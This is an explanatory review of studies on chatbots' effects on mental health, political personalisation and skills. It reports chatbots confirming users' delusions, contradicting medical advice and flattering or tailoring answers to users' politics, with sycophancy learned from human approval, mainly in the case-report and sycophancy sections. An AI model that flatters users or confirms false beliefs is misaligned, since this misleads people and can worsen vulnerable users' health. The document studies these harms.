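Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots, and some people talk to them for comfort or company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults at the start of a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found that 33% had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Such use becomes emotional dependence when a person finds the chatbot hard to give up, or when it displaces other relationships.

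Critics worry that emotional dependence on chatbots makes people lonelier, and they also blame chatbots for delusions and suicides. The evidence ranges from reports about single patients to randomised trials. Nearly all the evidence on delusions and suicides comes from the weaker kinds of study, while the trials mostly measure milder problems such as loneliness.

### Patients and lawsuits

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital because she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. They had found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, going back three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a cold, a mild fever and confusion, and had gone a week without sleep, so her doctors investigated physical causes too.

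Other case reports also include a possible cause besides the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who had a manic episode brought on by a substance, during which a chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. A chatbot may have made him worse, but he began spending most evenings with it only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment.

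A chat log can show what the chatbot wrote and when. If a chatbot tells someone to stop taking a medicine and the person stops that day, the log is good evidence that the chatbot was the cause in that one case. It is much harder to tell whether someone would have become psychotic without the chatbot.

Lawsuits have similar limits, and they also begin as one side's account. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide. The Straits Times called it the latest of several such suits (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A court may decide whether the company was to blame for a particular death, but not how often such deaths happen.

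Case reports and lawsuits can't show how often chatbots cause harm, because nobody knows how many similar people used one without harm. Some cases would occur by coincidence. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, one in 4,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, and 40% use chatbots. Even if chatbots had no effect, about 5,000 chatbot users would have a first psychotic episode every year, and some of their logs would contain disturbing conversations. Case reports were enough to expose thalidomide because the limb defects it caused were otherwise very rare, but psychosis and suicide are much more common.

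### Searching hospital records

Hospital records at least cover a known number of patients. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", Fortune (2026) reports. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost. Two researchers read the notes and judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions (11 patients).

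Those 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, but this is not the rate of harm. Doctors had mentioned chatbots in the records of only about one patient in 430, and presumably far more patients used them. Harmful use may therefore have gone unrecorded, while some of the 38 might have deteriorated anyway. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, considers the evidence sufficient to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That is reasonable as a precaution, but the study had no comparison group to test the claim.

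*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found records of chatbot conversations worsening psychosis for 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis in an American hospital system. These cases were most common among people in their first episode. Early psychosis may make people more vulnerable to a chatbot's influence, or doctors may ask new patients more about their recent habits.

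### What the companies count

AI companies have the conversations themselves, so they don't need to rely on a doctor's notes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier is a language model that checks a conversation for one feature, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

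The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 people who had been among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice feature. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Signs of emotional use appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Extremist viewing on YouTube was similarly concentrated. The signs became more frequent over time for a small group, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the increase.

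In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for all its users. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), 0.07% of people active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week. For suicidal planning or intent, that gives

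800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

This is a good reason for OpenAI to care how ChatGPT responds, but it does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Crisis helplines hear from many suicidal people without having caused their distress. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have been suicidal without it. Comparing users with non-users would not be enough, because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

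The count is also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose that 500 of every million users are unhealthily attached to ChatGPT, and that a classifier detects 90% of them, or 450 people, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. It would flag about 1,450 people per million, close to the 0.15% that OpenAI published, but fewer than a third of them would be unhealthily attached. The classifier could also miss people who never mention their attachment.

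Percentages like these can also seem to confirm one another when they measure different things. The American hospital study says that its 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. But the hospital figure is the share of psychosis patients whose records mention a harmful chatbot conversation, whereas OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania whatever their cause, so there is no reason to expect the figures to agree.

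Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for something closer to harm. They used Claude to rate 1.5 million of its conversations with users from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of conversations, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Severe attachment and severe dependence each appeared in more than one in 10,000. A severely dependent user might say they could not get through the day without the chatbot.

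A transcript rarely shows what the person did next, so most of these cases are only "potential". In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users, for example, sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it. Both rates are probably underestimates, since people seldom return to a chatbot to report regret. However, most distortions involved users who actively sought confirmation and built on it, so Claude may have strengthened many of these beliefs without creating them.

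The human check on the ratings was also fairly lenient. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so a "severe" rating would count as agreement if a person had chosen "moderate". Dependence develops over months, but the researchers examined conversations one at a time, and a single conversation can't show whether someone has stopped seeing friends.

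### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial and the companion study to Phang and colleagues' analysis. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

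None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had. Although both results come from the same trial, only the first comes from random assignment. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier without either causing the other. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) attributes what appears to be this correlation to "longitudinal experimental work", which could easily lead readers to think the experiment had shown that heavy use is harmful.

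Phang and colleagues describe voice more favorably in their summary of the same trial. They report that people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text "when controlling for usage duration". But if an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking longer, people who spent equal hours on different versions are no longer comparable, so the intention-to-treat comparison is more trustworthy.

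The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants were less lonely after four weeks and also socialised less, but either change might have happened without a chatbot. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. With about 327 people using each of the three modes, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was about 0.22 SD, according to the formula used earlier for Meta's experiments, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower that figure. The trial therefore doesn't rule out moderate effects.

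### Making the chatbot warmer

Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial that varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. They added or subtracted a pattern in the internal calculations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, as it wrote, which produced five versions ranging from cool and formal to warm and personal. The 2,028 participants were each asked to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial.

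| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with cooler ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher out of 100 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher out of 100 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | 0.04 SD better (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warmer versions increased attachment without improving or damaging average health. The narrow interval for emotional health makes an average effect larger than about 0.05 SD unlikely in either direction. People also enjoyed the warmer versions less over time. They found them 11 points more engaging than the less warm versions in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth.

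About 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, a combination Kirk and colleagues consider an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version of the chatbot instead of a cooler one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. This is evidence that a warmer chatbot can cause the pattern, but the pattern is only a mild sign of dependence. Nobody diagnosed these people with an addiction, and some would fall into the group by chance because their moods change from day to day.

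A moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. After scoring 100 models, Kirk and colleagues estimated that a typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the moderately warm version. Again, the four-week trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not detect an effect on health that was the same for warm and cool versions.

### Companions, a well-being app and two weeks without AI

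Studies of whether chatbots relieve loneliness get different results depending on what they compare the chatbot with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews an experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen person, though participants had first met that person briefly face to face. Companions may therefore be better than nothing but worse than a friend. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people, but this does not establish that the companionship is the cause.

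*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found benefits from Flourish, an app designed to improve students' well-being. Loneliness fell over the semester whether or not students got the app, presumably because they were making friends. It fell slightly faster with the app, by a standardised 0.03, and the sense of belonging rose by 0.04 more. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole improvement. The result is also weak evidence about products built to keep people talking, which have a different purpose from Flourish.

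Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD (implied 95% interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19) and led people to see others in person more often, but had no significant effect on mood or wider well-being.

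Emotional dependence probably does not explain this result. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. If losing that contact is the cause, a chatbot could make people slightly lonelier by being a convenient source of everyday help, such as recipes.

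The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew what they were giving up, and those in the two-week group stood to earn $80, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, though reweighting the data for this gave similar estimates. Two weeks later, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. They also said they were using AI much less, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no significant difference in use. The records were noisy and covered only ChatGPT, so they don't prove the answers wrong. But people who exaggerate how much an experiment changed their habits might also exaggerate how much better they feel.

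### Why a trial can miss a rare disaster

Suppose that a chatbot makes one user in 1,000 seriously ill, worsening that person's mental health by 2 SD, and does nothing to anyone else. The average effect is then

0.001 × 2 = 0.002 SD

By the same formula, a trial would need about 3.9 million people per group to detect this. Benefits to other users could also cancel out the harm in the average. If 10% of users improved by 0.2 SD and 1% worsened by 2 SD, the average effect would be zero.

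Counting severe harms directly is better than averaging outcomes across participants, but trials are still too small to rule out rare harms. If none of 2,000 people has a crisis during a trial, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends to about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. Among 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people. Trials also tend to make severe harm less likely than it is in ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants continuously for their safety, a protection that someone alone with a chatbot at night doesn't have.

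### How to look for rare harms

A case-control study avoids the need for millions of participants by starting with people who are already ill. Suppose researchers find 300 people who have just had a first psychotic episode and 600 similar people who have not. They learn that 60 people in each group used a chatbot for more than two hours a day in the year before. Then

odds ratio = (60 / 240) / (60 / 540) = 2.25

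Because psychosis is rare, this means heavy users were about 2.25 times as likely to develop it. That would not prove that chatbots were responsible, because psychosis often begins with months of poor sleep and withdrawal, which could lead someone to spend evenings with a chatbot. Researchers would therefore need dated chat logs from before the earliest symptoms, since patients and their families may not remember the order of events. No such study of chatbots and psychosis seems to have been published.

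Patient registries, which record diagnoses across a whole population, could show whether first episodes are becoming more common, but they don't usually record chatbot use. The American hospital study recommends that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about AI, which would fill part of that gap. Doctors could also report suspected harms to a central body, as they do with side effects of drugs. These reports would not give a rate, but a sudden cluster after a new model's release would be a reason to investigate. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), there was no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms at the time.

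The most informative data would come from linking companies' logs to the medical records of users who consent. Researchers could then follow millions of people and check whether hospital admissions changed when a company altered its chatbot. A company could also give an updated chatbot to randomly chosen users before everyone else. If 0.15% of people with the old version had a crisis during the test and 0.12% with the new one did, about 235,000 people per group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, would be enough to detect the difference.

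The outcome would have to be measured outside the chat. If the new version responded coldly to distress, users might stop mentioning their distress, and the company's classifiers would show an improvement. Phang and colleagues also think users should have to opt in to experiments on emotional well-being. That would protect people, but those who opted in might be healthier than those who refused, so the experiment could still underestimate the harm to the most vulnerable users.

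## Audits and experiments on chatbots that tell users what they want to hear

Pariser feared that algorithms would give each person a separate set of information. The closest claim about chatbots is that they give each user a version of the facts that suits their views, so that a liberal and a conservative who ask the same question get different answers. A search engine can only choose among existing pages, but a chatbot writes each answer anew and could adjust every sentence for the user.

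### How an answer comes to fit the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, and chatbots learn it largely from human approval. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual training. The chatbot writes four to nine answers to a prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. Developers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. The people doing the ranking tend to prefer agreeable answers, so the chatbot learns to give them.

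Even a slight preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect on a chatbot. Suppose people pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A model trained to predict these choices will score agreeable answers slightly higher, and a chatbot trained hard enough to maximise that score could end up agreeing almost always.

To agree with a user, the chatbot also needs some information about the user's views. People may state their politics or reveal them over several messages. Many chatbots have a memory, in which software saves notes from earlier conversations, such as the user's job, and adds some of them to the model's input. The model itself is the same for everyone, but users often can't see which notes it received.

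### The same question from invented users

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models, including GPT-5, multiple-choice survey questions. Sometimes they added a sentence in which the user identified as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. They then compared the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans on 500 questions that divide the parties.

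| What the user said about their politics | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican sentence had a larger effect, probably because the models already leaned left and had less room to move further left. The shifts are very large, but few people state their party and then ask a chatbot to pick an option from a list.

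Timoneda's 7,500 conversations with six AI systems were more natural. A scripted user chatted about a topic, gradually revealed an opinion, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for an answer. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 usually declined to take a position, but took one in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma 4 never took one.

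The answers varied much less on questions of fact. On climate change, where a score of 10 represented the scientific consensus, four of the six systems gave strong sceptics and firm believers answers within 0.2 points of each other. Gemma took no position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok 4.3 adapted the most, averaging 6.8 with strong sceptics and 8.4 with firm believers. It took the sceptics' side outright in about a quarter of its answers to them. All six systems condemned Nazism even when the user sympathised with it.

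*AI Pandering* (2026) found more adaptation on factual subjects. It had language models play users with different politics in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. However, a small shift in tone would count as much as a reversal in those percentages. Timoneda's results for vaccine safety were similar to those for climate change, so the safest reading is that chatbots readily adapt their opinions and emphasis, but adapt their main factual claims much less.

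Such results go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Grok 3 gave strongly liberal users an average answer of 9.2 on abortion when it took a position. Five months later, Grok 4.3 gave them between 3.9 and 4.7.

### Real accounts, with memory on and off

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, used real people's accounts. In the four days before the midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT's answers vary even for the same user, so comparing the two answers without memory measured this random variation, as comparing the identical accounts did in Hannák and colleagues' audit of Google. Two AI judges then rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without knowing whether memory had been on.

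With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's party. A Democrat's answers and a Republican's would therefore be about 0.2 SD further apart, which is less than a quarter of a point on the judges' scale. The project found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and attributes the slant to what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026), in a summary for Nieman Lab, quotes the qualification that answers with memory did differ in structure, including in their use of government websites. ChatGPT gave outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

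These results are preliminary, but they are the best evidence on what people get, because they come from real users with real histories. The average could still hide larger effects for some people, since ChatGPT may have stored no political notes on many of the 160 people and plenty on a few.

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested how a politically relevant note about the user affects models' responses. He gave six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the midterms, with the same ten search results each time. The only difference was the note, which was one or two sentences long and came just before the question.

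| Note about the user | Effect on the sources cited |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a particular publisher | That publisher appeared among the first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often |
| Identifies as a Republican | About one answer in five swapped a left-leaning source for a right-leaning one |
| Identifies as a Democrat | A small shift to the left, not significant |
| Distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity | A shift to the right as large as for Republicans, and 6.3 points more citations of an article containing misinformation |
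| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable effect |

The increase in citations of misinformation came from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 24% of its answers without the note about distrust and 54% with it, while OpenAI's models never cited the article. A chatbot may cite an article to rebut it, and the note made this article more relevant by saying that the user was working on a theory about the election.

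Still, a single sentence changed the sources considerably, whereas a month of clicking on Fox News made no measurable difference to Google's results in 2013. Hagar used his own test system, so ChatGPT or Claude might not retrieve such a note when someone asks about an election. If they don't, that may explain why the Princeton project found so little difference in sources.

Language models could also narrow what people see if companies used them to rank feeds. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three models people's recent YouTube viewing and asked them to reorder the site's suggestions. When the instructions mentioned only personalisation, the models narrowed the range of political views near the top. Two of them also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos to people who had watched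 such videos before. Asking the models to broaden the range and demote such videos substantially reduced the problem, and the new order still fitted people's interests better than YouTube's own.

### Errors that everyone gets

A chatbot can mislead voters without telling them what they want to hear. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports tests of seven AI services by Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. According to McQue, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part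 of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said the ordinary website gave comparable results.

These errors matter, but a wrong deadline misleads Democrats and Republicans alike. The errors would be evidence of a filter bubble only if they depended on the user's politics. If a chatbot gave wrong answers to 20% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats, and the two groups were the same size, the overall error rate would be 14%, the same as if it gave wrong answers to 14% of each group. The nonprofit took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and reported no comparison by users' politics, so its results don't show whether the errors depended on politics.

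It did find that the services refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. That puts voters who ask in Spanish at a disadvantage, but it is little evidence that the services tell users what they want to hear.

### What agreement does to people

An early experiment found that people also contribute to the problem through the questions they ask. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic with either a conventional search engine or a chatbot, both drawing on the same balanced set of documents. People's queries leaned further towards their existing opinion with the chatbot, which scored about 15% on a measure of this bias, compared with 1.5% for the search engine. In a second experiment, the score rose to 43% with a chatbot that agreed with the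 user's opinion.

In the first experiment, neither the search engine nor the chatbot significantly changed people's attitudes. But chatbot users favoured an article on their own side over an opposing one by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search users. People typed only three or four queries each, and the chatbot was based on GPT-4, so the experiment is better evidence of how people ask questions than of how today's chatbots affect opinions.

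Later experiments varied the chatbot's sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was. They gave 11 models accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers more highly, which gives companies a reason to keep it sycophantic.

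Some of this effect may come from the comparison chatbot, which may criticise users when it doesn't take their side. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, therefore used a comparison chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

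Ibrahim and colleagues' main trial assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one reduced people's satisfaction with their social lives by 0.20 SD and narrowed their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI by 0.19 SD. It did not make them more certain of their views or less intellectually humble, and they spent as much time with other people as before. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so the trial tested sycophancy without long-term personalisation. Ibrahim and colleagues did not report effects on political beliefs, but they cite an experiment in which one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme political views.

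A chatbot's agreement can mislead even a careful person who takes it as evidence. Suppose an honest adviser would confirm a correct hunch 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Someone who starts out undecided and gets three independent confirmations should then believe the hunch at odds of

(0.8 / 0.2)³ = 64 to 1

or about 98%. If the adviser agrees with everyone, the three confirmations are worth nothing and the person should still be at 50%. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), even users who reason perfectly can become convinced of something false in this way. Users who suspect sycophancy do so much less often.

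Experiments with people support the same conclusion. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and its default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to finding it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' wrong beliefs than a more sycophantic one.

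### Chatbots that contradict their users

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. Timoneda cites a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots that spoke as Democrats or Republicans reduced polarization by defying what people expected of each party. But researchers designed these conversations, so they show what a chatbot can do when someone instructs it to disagree, and conspiracy theorists are unlikely to give that instruction outside a study.

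In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), ordinary chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. Users who are corrected that often aren't in much of a filter bubble, although the remaining quarter leaves room for harm.

Chatbots might even make people's opinions more alike. Millions of people use the same few models, and all six in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit leaned the same way when the user said nothing about politics. Sharma, Liao and Xiao cite an experiment in which people who wrote with the help of a biased model moved towards its opinion.

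Personalised answers could still bring users' opinions closer together. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion to strong liberals and strong conservatives were 3.6 points apart on a ten-point scale, and those users' own views are presumably much further apart. If both groups moved towards the answers they got, the gap between them would shrink. It would not shrink if conservatives took a middling answer as permission to keep their view, or stopped using the chatbot. Convergence is much less likely with DeepSeek, whose answers were about 8 points apart when it took a position. The audits measured only the chatbots' answers, so they can't show which way users' opinions move.

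### What is still missing

The audits have established that chatbots give different people different answers, though the difference was small in real ChatGPT accounts. The next step of the claim, that this narrows what people see, has only partial support. A slightly slanted chatbot answer may still include more opposing views than the partisan website someone would otherwise have read, and none of these studies recorded all the information people saw.

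On the third step, experiments have shown that a chatbot's agreement can change how people judge their own conflicts, and sometimes their political views after one conversation. These experiments have not tracked political attitudes over months of personalised answers. The fourth step, harm to society, is untested.

An experiment on the third step would be fairly easy to run, because ChatGPT users can turn memory off. Researchers could pay a random half of volunteers to keep it off for several months. They would need about 6,300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD on political attitudes, by the formula used for Meta's experiments. Turning memory off can't undo the effects of earlier answers, so the trial should include people who have just started using a chatbot.

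## Tests of skill, thinking and variety of ideas after AI use

Critics who say AI causes "epistemic decline", a general weakening of knowledge and thinking, usually mean one of three things. AI could make people lose skills, keep learners from gaining them, or make people's ideas more alike. Researchers can measure all three, but the results depend on when they measure. Someone might work better with AI, do worse on the day they lose access, and be no different a few years later.

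### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the software arrived and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months or so afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

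Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived. The centres could then take more patients from the waiting list, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could explain the drop. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, which took up capacity previously used for screening, so the doctors may not have been any busier.

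A more serious possibility is that the mix of patients changed. People from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although such software usually raises detection. Either fewer adenomas to find or a loss of skill too large for the software to make up for would lower the rates both with and without AI. The fall to 25.3% was not statistically significant, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

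Detection rates fell most among the doctors who started with the highest rates. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the fourteen men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. Unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed, a pattern called regression to the mean. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started highest.

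Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They had almost 28 years of experience on average, and Osmani doubted that they could lose the skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI pay less attention to spotting growths and more to other parts of the job. Budzyń and two colleagues replied to this and other letters, saying that their study raised hypotheses that trials should now test.

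### Later tests in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of colonoscopies before they used AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

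For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. The 95% interval extends down to about 23%, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, and afterwards did about the same as before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Trainees would normally improve over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, so the lack of change could hide a small loss.

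Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps unaided work suffers only while people rely on AI, and recovers once they stop. One test of this comes from a Japanese hospital, where Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. This was not a randomised trial either, and growing experience could have offset a loss.

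A temporary dip is therefore still plausible, but the longer studies found no sign of lasting damage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Learning with a chatbot

Learners may be more vulnerable than experienced doctors because they have not yet acquired the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on their own, then took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes only, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version of that chatbot. The tutoring version had the correct solutions, a list of common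 mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores from 28 to about 42 out of 100 but lowered exam scores from 32 to about 27. The study's widely quoted 17% figure is this five-point drop divided by the average exam score of students without AI. The tutoring version raised practice scores to about 64 and left exam scores almost unchanged.

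Students' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues found that its mistakes lowered practice scores much more than exam scores, and concluded that the main cause of the harm was students copying answers instead of working them out. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem.

An experiment with a newer model supports this. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults practise fractions online, some of them with GPT-5, which already had the correct solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On three final problems, people who had used it solved 57% and those who had never had it solved 74%, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations.

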